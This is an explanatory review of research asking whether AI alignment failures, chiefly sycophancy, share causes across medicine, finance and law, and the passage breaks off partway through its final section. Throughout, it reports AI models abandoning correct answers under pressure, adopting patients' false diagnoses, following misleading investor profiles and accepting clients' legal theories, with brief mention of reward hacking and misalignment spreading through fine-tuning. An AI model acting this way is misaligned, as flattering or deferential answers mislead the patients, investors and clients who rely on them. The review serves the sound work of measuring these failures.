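# Do AI alignment failures carry over between medicine, finance and law?

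## What it means for a failure to carry over between sectors

Large language models learn from very large collections of text and produce text such as answers, summaries, contracts and advice. A handful of companies build the strongest ones and sell the same models to hospitals, banks and law firms. Researchers who test the models report failures in all three sectors, and many of the reports are similar. The failures may have one origin, or each sector may have its own problems that only look similar.

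Studies in medicine, finance and law have each described models going along with a person who is wrong. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models played the clinician while a patient pressed a mistaken belief about the illness for three turns. When that belief was close to the true diagnosis, the models switched their leading diagnosis to it in an average of 32.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna switched least often, in 10.7% and 15.7% of cases. In finance, *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents that used tools and worked through tasks in several steps. Most of the models failed when the input included a user preference that contradicted the correct answer. In law, *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients and write a legal memo. In its example of the failure, a client has a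 theory of why something is legally invalid, and the model accepts it, asks questions that invite the client to confirm it, and states it in the memo as a conclusion.

That looks like one failure in three settings. But in another test by Zhao and colleagues, users argued against correct answers, roughly as the patient did, and the financial agents lost little accuracy.

### Alignment failure and lack of skill

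An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues or expresses something other than what its users or developers intended, rather than merely lacking the skill to do what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines misalignment as a tendency of an AI to apply its capabilities against what people intend or value, or against their norms. Both definitions assume that the AI has the relevant capability, which is often in doubt.

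Suppose a doctor asks a model to confirm the wrong antibiotic dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the model agrees. The model may not know the dose is wrong. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury on continuous kidney replacement therapy. The recommendations varied widely and often disagreed with the published evidence. These failures show a lack of skill, because no user was pushing for a wrong number.

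But the model may also know the right dose and give in to pressure anyway. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When helpfulness backfires*. They used drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, and five models that could match the two names almost perfectly. They made requests that only make sense if the names belong to different drugs, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied 50 times out of 50. Those models are old now, but the design is still the right one because it establishes that the model has the knowledge before applying pressure.

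Not every study of deference takes this precaution throughout. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the researchers ran some medical trials over several turns and kept only those in which the model's first answer was correct, so a later reversal cannot come from ignorance. In their ordinary single-turn trials the false claim arrives together with the question. A wrong answer that matches the claim then counts as sycophantic, though the model might have got the question wrong anyway. (They also ran a version that supplied the verified answer to the model in advance, which goes some way to meet the worry.)

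Chance is a further explanation, since a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split model errors into bias, which goes the same way each time, and variance, which differs from run to run. They found that variance makes up a larger share of errors the longer a model reasons and acts. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) applies a related idea to multiple-choice medical questions, using a score that corrects for erratic answer changes. The correction assumes that these changes fall evenly on all the wrong options. Suppose a model switches to the wrong option the user suggested in 30 cases out of 100, and to each of two other wrong options in 10. Under that assumption, about 10 of the 30 switches are noise and 20 are deference. This is a strong assumption, since some wrong answers are more tempting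 than others.

A fairly definite test for deference is to ask the model for the dose several times without suggesting one, then ask again with the doctor's number. If the model reliably gives the right dose at first and stops only when the doctor names a different one, it has deferred.

Benchmark scores can hide an alignment failure or make a capability failure look like one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a model that became misaligned after training against its own beliefs, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about one point of where it began. A test of knowledge alone would have missed the change. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports near-zero scores for small models on a test of whether agents achieve what users want. In 14 of the 18 failed episodes that the researchers audited, the small models had looped on identical calls or run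 out of room to work, so those failures reveal little about alignment. DLawBench probably includes both alignment and capability failures. Its models did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk, which points to weak interviewing at least as much as to giving in.

### One model, several sectors

In this report, a sector is an area of professional use with its own rules and regulators. The sectors covered are medicine, finance and law. They differ in, among other things, what counts as good conduct. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested models' professional judgement on confidentiality, autonomy and honesty. On confidentiality, models chose appropriate actions 90.6% of the time in medicine and 97.9% in finance. Their honesty scores varied by only 1.1 points across professional settings.

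Most of the model stays the same across sectors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first pre-train a model on a huge and varied body of data, which gives it general knowledge and a command of language. They then refine it in post-training, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specific set of examples. After that, developers or their customers connect the model to databases, add filters and an interface, and release a product.

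AI products for different sectors can share a model and diverge only late in development, as Anthropic's Claude products show. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. In May it released 10 agents for financial work (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks*, 2026) and 12 legal plugins (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, 2026). Other companies' products may also use the same model. For example, Thomson Reuters has rebuilt CoCounsel Legal, its main legal AI product, on Anthropic's technology (LawSites, 2026).

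A shared cause is a single feature of the training, the model or the task that produces failures in more than one sector. Pre-training and general post-training are obvious places to look, because they shape the model that every customer uses. The task is easier to overlook. Patients, investors and litigants all hope for a good outcome and have incomplete information, and a failure caused by that situation could appear in models that have no training in common.

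Three failures that might carry over between sectors recur in the research. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour the user's views or wishes over a correct or independent answer. Specification gaming is scoring well on a stated measure without achieving the goal it stands for; researchers call it reward hacking when it happens in training. Miscalibration is a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, but often are not.

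### Why symptoms are a poor guide

Deference can produce mistakes that look very different from one another, so the type of mistake doesn't always reveal the cause. In the clinic, deference changes a diagnosis. When Chen and colleagues' models explained why a drug is safer than itself, they invented pharmacology, which a fact-checker would classify as an unsupported claim, a statement that the model presents as fact and no source backs. The client's theory in the legal memo would be classified the same way. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a list of ten recognised failures in which sycophancy and hallucination, the common name for unsupported claims, are separate items. Separating them is sensible for measuring behaviour, but anyone who counts causes from such a list will count some of them twice.

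The opposite problem is harder to spot. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares two behaviours that most people would call sycophancy. In one, the model abandons a correct statement of fact when the user pushes back. In the other, it gives up a neutral position and adopts the user's opinion. For each behaviour, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the reply is sycophantic, and then tested it on the other behaviour. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

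The probe for facts scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Google's Gemma-3-12B, but 0.91 on facts and only 0.61 on opinions in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Adjusting the models' internal activity directly gave similar results. Adjustments that suppressed or raised one behaviour worked about as well on the other in Gemma, but much less well in Llama. The two behaviours seem to share a mechanism in Gemma and have largely separate ones in Llama, so whether a symptom has one cause or two can depend on the model.

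In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found a split of this kind even between replies that look identical. A model repeats the user's answer whether it is agreeing with a true claim or a false one. The two kinds of agreement were represented by almost the same direction in the models' early layers but by separate directions in later layers, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken either with little effect on the other. Ignorance does not explain the difference, because they used only questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

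What looks like an alignment failure in another sector may still be ignorance. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) examined 121 failures from 11 models in scenarios where a change of circumstances should have changed the model's choice. Most of the models acknowledged the new circumstances every time but commonly rejected a whole class of action anyway. Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged them in only 59% of its failures, which suggests that it often missed them.

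### Four tests of a shared cause

Since symptoms settle so little, the case for a shared cause has to come from how failures move together. Four tests are available, in rising order of strength:

1. The pattern test: the same kind of failure appears in several sectors.
2. The ranking test: models that do badly in one sector also do badly in another.
3. The spillover test: changing a model in one sector changes its behaviour in another.
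4. The transfer test: a detector or remedy built in one sector works in another.

The medical, financial and legal cases all pass the pattern test, but the test is easy to pass. The three studies applied different pressures and counted different things as failure. Researchers who look for sycophancy in a new sector will also tend to describe what they find as sycophancy.

The ranking test is stricter, but general capability confounds it because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. The research group Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). A model that ranks low on both medical and legal accuracy may therefore simply be weak overall.

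If general capability correlates with a safety score in medicine at a and with one in finance at b, and nothing else connects the two scores, they will still correlate with each other at about a × b. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports such correlations for the chat models of the time. Resistance to sycophancy correlated with capability at −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. If the safety scores in both sectors had that same correlation with capability, and no other link, they would correlate with each other at −0.67 × −0.67, or about 0.45.

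Whether similar calibration results across sectors point to a shared alignment cause depends on how calibration is measured. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between predicted probabilities and outcomes, correlated at 0.955 with accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error, which compares stated confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, correlated at only 0.20. Agreement between sectors on the Brier score would therefore be almost no evidence of a shared alignment cause, since accuracy could explain it, while agreement on calibration error would be hard to explain that way.

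The standard correction for capability is a partial correlation. If r is the raw correlation between the two sectors, and a and b are their correlations with capability, the part that capability does not explain is (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). With a and b at −0.67, a raw correlation of 0.60 shrinks to about 0.27. The correction is reliable only if capability is measured well and the sample includes many models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores across seven models, but it was +0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model samples from the larger group gave correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

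Even a clean result on the ranking test would leave it unclear whether a model's behaviour in the three sectors has a common cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises the same doubt about capability. One statistical component captures about half the variation in benchmark scores, which could reflect a single underlying ability but could equally reflect developers working separately on every skill because customers want them all. Similarly, a careful company may fix its model's medical, financial and legal behaviour one after another, and the model will then rank well in all three with no common cause inside it.

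Experiments avoid this problem by changing a model's training in one subject and measuring its behavior in another. In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical data went on to give misaligned answers to legal and security questions. This counts as spillover and shows that a failure can spread between sectors inside a model, but it doesn't show that everyday failures spread this way. Models also differ in how susceptible they are. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared fine-tuning on code with fine-tuning on medical data and found that, for 10 of 12 models, either both damaged performance on a truthfulness test or neither did. With so few models, this agreement was not statistically significant, and model size may explain much of it, since larger models suffered more damage in both subjects.

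The transfer test is the most demanding because the detector or remedy has to work on a failure outside its training. Chen and colleagues came close to running one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical requests about drugs, with refusals as the target answers. On cancer drugs outside the training set, its refusals of illogical requests rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and the improvement carried over to questions about singers, writers and geography. But all of those test sets used the same trick of giving one thing two names, and none came from finance or law. The fine-tuned model also complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests, which matters because a remedy that makes a model refuse more of everything will appear to work in any sector.

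A detector can also score well by giving the same answer every time. On R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work, Wang and colleagues calculated that always answering "unsafe" earns 0.690 on the main measure, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. Testing whether a detector carries over from medicine to law therefore requires a measure, such as AUC, on which a constant answer does no better than chance. Tests of a remedy need to include legitimate requests as well as bad ones.

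## Sycophancy in medical, financial and legal use

Sycophancy in medicine, finance and law may have a shared cause, because part of post-training rewards replies people prefer, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. If that training rewards agreement, every product built on the resulting model should inherit some of the tendency to agree.

### How preference training can reward agreement

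Preference training usually has two stages. First, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the one they like better, and the developer trains a separate model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This process can reward flattery even if no rater wants it, because a rater who sees one reply that confirms the user's view and another that corrects it may not know which is right, and may pick the more agreeable one.

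Training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong one in the model. If raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one with probability p, the usual statistical model of such choices gives a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)) between the two replies. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds that the model agrees by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. For example, raters might favour agreement 55 to 45, with a β of 0.1 and a model that initially agrees with mistaken users 10% of the time. Training would raise its odds of agreeing from 0.11 to 0.83, so it would agree about 45% of the time.

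Those numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies another. But Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) reached the same qualitative result. According to the summary in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), training amplifies agreement whenever the learned reward favours agreeing replies over correcting ones.

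There is also evidence from real models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* notes in its survey of earlier work that Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to human preference data, and that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained to be warmer validated more of their users' false beliefs. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

The explanation does not specify which questions a model will give way on. Raters can easily spot a wrong capital city, so they should usually prefer the correct reply to such questions. They are much less likely to catch a wrong reading of a regulation. The same training could therefore produce a model that holds firm on some questions and gives way on others, so the results of the sector studies may depend on which questions they used.

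### Medicine

*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* tested models on MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and on the health questions from MMLU-Pro, which have ten options. For each question a model answered correctly, the researchers added one sentence giving the user's opinion that a wrong option was right, and repeated this for every wrong option. In a second version, the user also claimed to be a medical expert.

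On MedQA, a plain suggestion had very little effect on the stronger models. On a scale where 1 means adopting every wrong suggestion, GPT-5.2 scored 0.03, DeepSeek V3.1 0.04 and Mistral Large 3 0.10. With an expert user, GPT-5.2 rose to 0.17, DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.27 and Mistral Large 3 to 0.31, though OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b reached only 0.05. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.2's expert-user score as 0.05 or lower, but its results table lists 0.17, which fits the model's 11-point loss of accuracy.) Scores were lower on MMLU-Pro than on MedQA.

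These scores already include the correction for erratic answer changes, which made little difference for the larger models. With an expert user, it lowered Llama-3 70B's score from 0.30 to 0.29 and left the largest Qwen3 model's at 0.38, so chance is a poor explanation for why these models gave in to the user. Increasing model size reduced the score much more for plain suggestions than for expert users. From the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 235-billion-parameter one, the score fell from 0.30 to 0.09 for plain suggestions, but only from 0.52 to 0.38 for experts.

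Some deference to a doctor is sensible, since doctors are right about medicine more often than other people. But a model that treated expertise as evidence should react in much the same way wherever the expertise is mentioned, and these models didn't. When the researchers moved the role into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) by describing the model as an assistant to a medical expert, GPT-5.2 fell back to 0.03 and DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.10.

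*Why LLMs Give In* tested five open-weight models in 1.2 million trials, using 500 questions from a collection based on US National Institutes of Health websites. The trials varied the user's role, the evidence the user offered, when the user made the false claim, and whether the system prompt contained the verified answer. Models gave in to 2.53% of false claims that came with the question, and to 6.99% of those that challenged a correct answer the model had already given. In these challenges, the odds of a model giving in were 2.62 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson, and 2.19 times as high for a medical student.

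Citing several fake sources raised the sycophancy rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when the user did it in an opening question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the user did it while challenging an earlier answer. In the written reasoning of two of the models, 24.1% of sentences assessed the user's claim when the fake sources came in a challenge, compared with 18.2% when they came in the opening question. Models may detect the fake sources in a challenge because they have already answered the question and have only the challenge left to assess.

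More thinking did not always help, however. When challenged, models that spent very little of their reasoning on re-examining their answer gave in less than 2% of the time, while those that spent over 40% on it gave in about 77% of the time. Re-examining an answer could make a model more likely to give in, or a model that is already about to give in may re-examine its answer more.

The rate for challenges also varied by model, from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. GPT-OSS-120B also judged every reply, including its own, which could have biased the results in its favor. But its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample, so bias probably isn't the whole reason for its low rate.

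Whether a model gave in to a challenge depended even more on the question than on the model. Moving up one standard deviation among questions multiplied the odds of giving in by 16, compared with 5.6 among models. The rate was 16.6% for questions on epidemiology and risk factors, such as how many people have a given disease, and at most 5.5% for every other category.

Models gave way more often in diagnosis, which is more open than an exam question or a factual query. *The Patient Is Always Right?* tested nine models, with their reasoning modes off, on 1,391 cases. The simulated patients' false beliefs ranged from a near miss to an invented disease, and on average the models adopted them in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 43.0% for a patient who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of dismissal by doctors, and 12.6% to 21.9% for patients who argued in other ways. Gemma-3-27B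 accepted an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome", in half of its conversations, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

When a patient only expressed doubt and named no disease, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. This looks more like searching for an answer the patient will accept than adopting the patient's view, since the patient had offered none. Counting only adopted beliefs misses these changes. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of near-miss conversations, far more often than it adopted the patient's belief. Before the patient objected, most models rarely dropped a diagnosis they rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, but they often did afterwards.

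The study also includes a small test of sector training, comparing Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version that Google trained further on medical material. When the patient's belief was a near miss, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations and Gemma in 79.2%. Training in one sector can evidently reduce yielding in that sector, but the researchers did not test whether MedGemma also yielded less outside medicine.

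Sycophancy seems to be even more common with medical images. In *EchoBench* (2025), most models gave sycophantic answers more than 60% of the time, and the best commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 45.98% of the time. Those models are now old, but even without them, rates within medicine range from below 1% to above 40%, so a single rate for the sector would mean very little.

### Finance

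Zhao and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, tested eight models on two sets of financial questions, FinanceBench and Finance Agent. FinanceBench puts the relevant material in the prompt. In Finance Agent, the model has to use tools to find figures in company filings and then calculate with them. After the model answered, the user told it that it was wrong and should try again, and in some cases also proposed a different, incorrect answer.

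On FinanceBench, this pushback often lowered accuracy only slightly or not at all. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 0.87 at first, 0.91 after the user told it to try again, and 0.87 when the user proposed a wrong answer. Kimi-K2-Thinking's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.76 when the user proposed a wrong answer.

Wrong proposals lowered accuracy more on Finance Agent than on FinanceBench. GPT-5.2 again lost no accuracy, scoring 0.69 with a wrong proposal and 0.67 without one, but Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.65 to 0.44 and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 0.50 to 0.22. Five of the eight models lost between about a third and just over half of their accuracy. The paper summarizes the drops from pushback as low to modest, which fits FinanceBench much better than Finance Agent.

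Part of the loss may come from having to do a long task twice. Kimi-K2-Thinking's score fell to 0.38 when the user only told it to try again. Claude Opus 4.5's score barely changed under the same prompt, at 0.63, so most of its loss came from the wrong answer that the user proposed. Such an answer is easier to check on FinanceBench, where the model has the text in front of it, than on Finance Agent, where it must search the filings again. That could explain the difference between the two benchmarks, although the researchers did not design the comparison to test this, and Finance Agent is also harder overall.

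On FinanceBench, user profiles lowered accuracy more than pushback did. The researchers wrote profiles of users whose beliefs, preferences and past behaviour pointed away from the correct answer, and put them in the prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.89 to 0.55. With a neutral passage in the same place, GPT-5.2 scored 0.83, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop. When GPT-5.2 received the profile through a memory tool instead, it scored 0.79. The models' answers seldom mentioned the profile's influence; 26% of GPT-5.2's did.

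Whether this counts as sycophancy depends on the question. A client's attitude to risk should affect a recommendation, but not the answer to a question about a company's reported revenue. The researchers count every departure from the reference answer as an error, which would overstate the problem wherever a profile gave the model a good reason to answer differently. They partly allow for this by separately counting the wrong answers in which the model did not acknowledge the profile. Such unexplained changes are harder to defend, and they made up 76% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers.

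Using a second model to strip biased preferences out of the prompt helped somewhat, raising GPT-5.2's score on FinanceBench from 0.49 to 0.67. Fine-tuning a model on financial examples that contained misleading profiles did not make it robust.

### Law

In legal work, a model can also defer to a document's author. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) studied this and ran a medical version of the test on the same models. Its 1,127 legal questions concern the effect of one European Union act on another, such as whether it repeals the other or extends its validity. The medical questions come from MedQA. Each model answered with accurate background documents and then with documents that the researchers had altered to imply a wrong answer. The instructions allowed the models to disregard documents that seemed misleading.

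| Model | Law, accurate documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, accurate documents | Medicine, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 79.8% | 17.7% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 86.1% | 20.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 68.0% | 31.8% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 87.3% | 19.5% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.4% | 13.7% | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92.5% | 13.4% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
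| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.5% | 14.0% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

With altered documents, most of the models scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, so the documents were leading them to wrong answers. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that the weakness is worst in law. Their accuracy figures support this for the two GPT-OSS models and slightly for Gemini, but the other four models did worse in medicine. The paper's graph shows accuracy falling faster in law as the alterations increase, but it covers only GPT-OSS 20B.

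They also report that larger models defer more to misleading citations. On their index of resistance, GPT-OSS 120B scores 8.7% and Llama-3.1 8B scores 46.9%. The index simplifies to (1 − G) / (1 − C), where G is accuracy with accurate documents and C is accuracy with altered ones, so lower accuracy with accurate documents makes a model appear more resistant. If GPT-OSS 120B had matched Llama's lower accuracy with accurate documents and kept its own accuracy with altered ones, its index would have been about 37%. Most of the reported gap therefore reflects the difference in the models' accuracy with accurate documents.

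The legal result also needs careful interpretation because the researchers intended the questions to be unanswerable without the source documents, but models given no documents answered between 43.7% and 70.5% of them correctly. A model may therefore have relied on an altered regulation because it had no other source, or it may have known the law and abandoned it. These are different behaviours, and neither involves deferring to the user, so the result is at most closely related to sycophancy.

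DLawBench tests something closer to the ordinary meaning of sycophancy. Zhang and colleagues built it from 461 Chinese and US court cases. Legal experts wrote two accounts of each case, one of what the client believes and one of what the court found. A simulated client speaks from the first account, and a panel of AI judges grades the model's memo against both. The researchers look for sycophancy in the difference between how many of the facts a model gathers and how many of them it treats correctly in the memo. A model that gathers the client's story and repeats it uncritically will score well on gathering facts but badly on treating them correctly.

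In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it scored only 10% for treating the facts correctly. Its memo reported the client's account accurately but got the main issue wrong. The model had accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, and never established whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus.

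Across the whole of DLawBench, GPT-5.5, the best model, scored 0.837 for gathering facts but only 0.583 for treating them correctly. This gap could reflect poor legal analysis as well as sycophancy, and DLawBench can't separate the two because it has no version of the case without the client's framing. It also doesn't report a rate of sycophancy.

In these legal interviews, models did almost as well with clients who questioned and challenged them as with cooperative ones, which suggests that pressure was not the main problem. The client's story harmed the models' performance even when the client did not insist on it. In medicine, by contrast, challenging a model was an effective way to change its answer.

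### Whether the sector or the task predicts yielding

The studies of medicine, finance and law used different questions and different kinds of pressure, so they cannot show whether the sectors themselves differ. Yang and colleagues applied the same kinds of pressure to different tasks. They gave eight models, with reasoning switched off, 200 questions each. After the model's first answer, the user pushed a particular alternative three times, more directly each time. The researchers ran every question under 13 conditions, including plain repetition, logical fallacies and emotional appeals. Two AI judges labelled the 103,939 replies, which included further runs of two models at maximum reasoning.

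They model the probability that a model adopts the user's answer as a function of four interacting factors: verification cost, guardrail, model and pressure. Verification cost is how much work a model must do to check a user's claim. A guardrail is a trained rule that the model would break by agreeing, such as a rule against taking sides in politics. Verification cost and guardrail together define the type of task.

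The researchers used logic puzzles to measure exactly how much work it takes to check a user's claim. In one puzzle, a list of clues determines who lives in which house and owns which pet, and the user insists that the Dane owns the dog. The researchers measured the work as the smallest number of clues that together rule this out, which they computed with a solver. They then wrote pairs of questions on the same puzzle, one where a single clue ruled out the user's claim and one where it took between four and 16. All eight models adopted the false claim more often when ruling it out took more clues, by between 7.3 and 43.1 percentage points. Pooled across models, the adoption rate was 6.4% when one clue was enough and 48.0% when 12 or 16 were necessary.

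| Type of task | What checking the claim takes | Guardrail | Adoption of the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked facts | One lookup | Correct answer exists | 1.3% |
| Shallow puzzles | One clue | Correct answer exists | 6.4% |
| Deep puzzles | Four to 16 clues | Correct answer exists | 29.7% |
| Unknowable quantities | No check possible | Truthfulness | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | No check possible | Neutrality | 13.1% |
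| Personal choices | No check possible | None | 77.0% |

To compare the factors, Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model of adoption and removed each factor in turn. They measured fit by McFadden's R², which is zero when the factors predict no better than the average rate and approaches one as the predictions become perfect. The full model scored 0.523. Removing the type of task cost 0.485, removing the choice of AI model cost 0.139, and removing the form of pressure cost 0.009. (The losses add up to more than the total because each removal also takes out the factor's interactions with the others.)

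These figures depend partly on which tasks the researchers chose. A set that ranges from naming the capital of France to choosing between a bath and a walk is bound to make the task look important. In a narrower set, differences between models or between users would matter more, and the medical studies support this. The patient with the rare disease was about twice as persuasive as the next most persuasive patient, and physicians had well over twice the odds of laypeople. So the finding that the form of pressure hardly matters should not be applied to diagnosis. Which question is asked does seem to matter there too, since *Why LLMs Give In*, which used only medical questions, also found more variation among questions than among models.

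The best evidence against a simple sector effect is that sycophancy varies widely within one subject. Yang and colleagues tested the same models under the same pressure on mental-health questions that included clinical facts, such as the number of the US crisis line, and personal choices about wellbeing, such as whether to mute a draining friend for a week or talk to them. On clinical facts with a single definite answer, no model adopted the user's wrong answer more than 5.8% of the time. On personal choices, the rates ranged from 38.6% for Grok-4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini-3-Flash.

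The 77.0% shows how readily models endorse a user's preference between two reasonable options. It does not estimate how often they endorse harmful choices. Endorsing a harmless choice, such as having a bath, is a minor failure at most. The results still give some cause for concern, because in 53 of the 303 conversations where a model offered crisis resources, it also endorsed the user's choice.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found a similar pattern in real use. An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The rate was higher for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%), but health, money and legal matters did not stand out. In conversations about relationships, Claude gets only one side of the story and can check almost none of it, and people push back more often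 than they do on other topics.

### Abandoning a known answer or deferring on an unknown one

A high rate of sycophancy on hard questions can mean that models give up answers they could work out, or that they adopt the user's answer when they can't solve the question. Yang and colleagues separated the two cases. They classed a puzzle question as solvable for a model if its first answer was right in at least 80% of the other conditions, and as unsolvable if it was right in at most 20%. On deep puzzles, models gave up the answer in 3.5% of conversations (11 of 310) when they could solve the question, and adopted the user's answer in 35.5% (114 of 321) when they could not. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in 1 of 80 conversations on questions it could solve and in 13 of 24 on questions it could not.

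Sycophancy clearly fits the definition of an alignment failure only when a model abandons a correct answer it can produce. If the model defers to the user because it can't produce the answer, the problem begins with a lack of skill. The reply should still state that the model can't verify the claim, because a user who is told "yes, you're right" will take it for confirmation.

This affects how to read the medical studies that started from a correct first answer, because a model can get one answer right by luck or with little confidence. Under Yang and colleagues' stricter 80% rule, some of what those studies count as abandoned knowledge would probably count as deference instead.

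Some sycophancy remains even when checking the user's claim takes almost no effort. In *Why LLMs Give In*, models with the verified answer in the system prompt still gave in to 6.30% of challenges, compared with 7.80% without it. For epidemiology and risk factors, the rate was 13.7% even with the answer supplied. A learned preference for agreement can explain these cases, unlike the difficulty of checking. The five models were open-weight and mostly not recent, so this remaining sycophancy may be smaller in current models.

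If deference comes from being unable to check, more reasoning should reduce it. Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning effort. Luna solved 98.1% of the deep puzzles on the first try, up from 24.4%, and its adoption of wrong answers fell from 12.5% to zero. Sonnet 5 solved 100%, up from 69.9%, and its adoption fell from 19.2% to zero. The researchers excluded Sonnet 5's replies on some of the largest puzzles because it ran out of room. Among the conversations they could observe at both effort levels, its adoption fell by 7.8 percentage points.

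Maximum reasoning reduced sycophancy far less on personal choices, which have no correct answer to work out. Sonnet 5's endorsements fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but Luna's fell only from 91.0% to 89.6%. Reasoning seems to reduce sycophancy that comes from not knowing the answer, but only sometimes sycophancy that comes from a tendency to agree.

*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* reports that reasoning versions of Qwen3 perform far worse when an expert makes the suggestion, because their reasoning ends up justifying the expert's answer. But its detailed results list identical figures for plain and expert suggestions in every one of these models, which suggests a mistake in the table or in the claim.

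*The Patient Is Always Right?* tested the same two current models, also with reasoning off, so the results can be roughly compared. The near-miss rates, 10.7% for Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for Luna, are well above the rates for easily checked facts, similar to those for deep puzzles, and far below those for personal choices. Diagnosis requires combining many clues, so these rates are roughly what one would expect if sycophancy depends on how hard an answer is to check. However, the studies measured adoption differently, and nobody has counted the clues needed to rule out a diagnosis.

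Yang and colleagues included no legal or financial questions, so extending their result to those sectors is partly guesswork. A figure in a company's accounts resembles an easily checked fact if the filing is in the prompt. Working out whether a chain of regulations leaves an old rule in force resembles a deep puzzle. Deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, or to invest one's savings in a friend's business, is much like the personal choices. If these resemblances hold, each sector contains some tasks on which models almost never change their answers and others on which they agree with almost anything. The gap between FinanceBench and Finance Agent fits that prediction, but it is a single comparison made for another purpose.

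### How sycophancy does on the four tests

Sycophancy passes the pattern test. Models defer to mistaken patients and doctors in medicine, to investors' profiles in finance and to clients' theories in law, and preference training gives a reason to expect the same behavior in any field. The evidence is weaker in law than in medicine, because DLawBench cannot distinguish deference from poor analysis, and Molfetta and colleagues studied deference to documents rather than to people.

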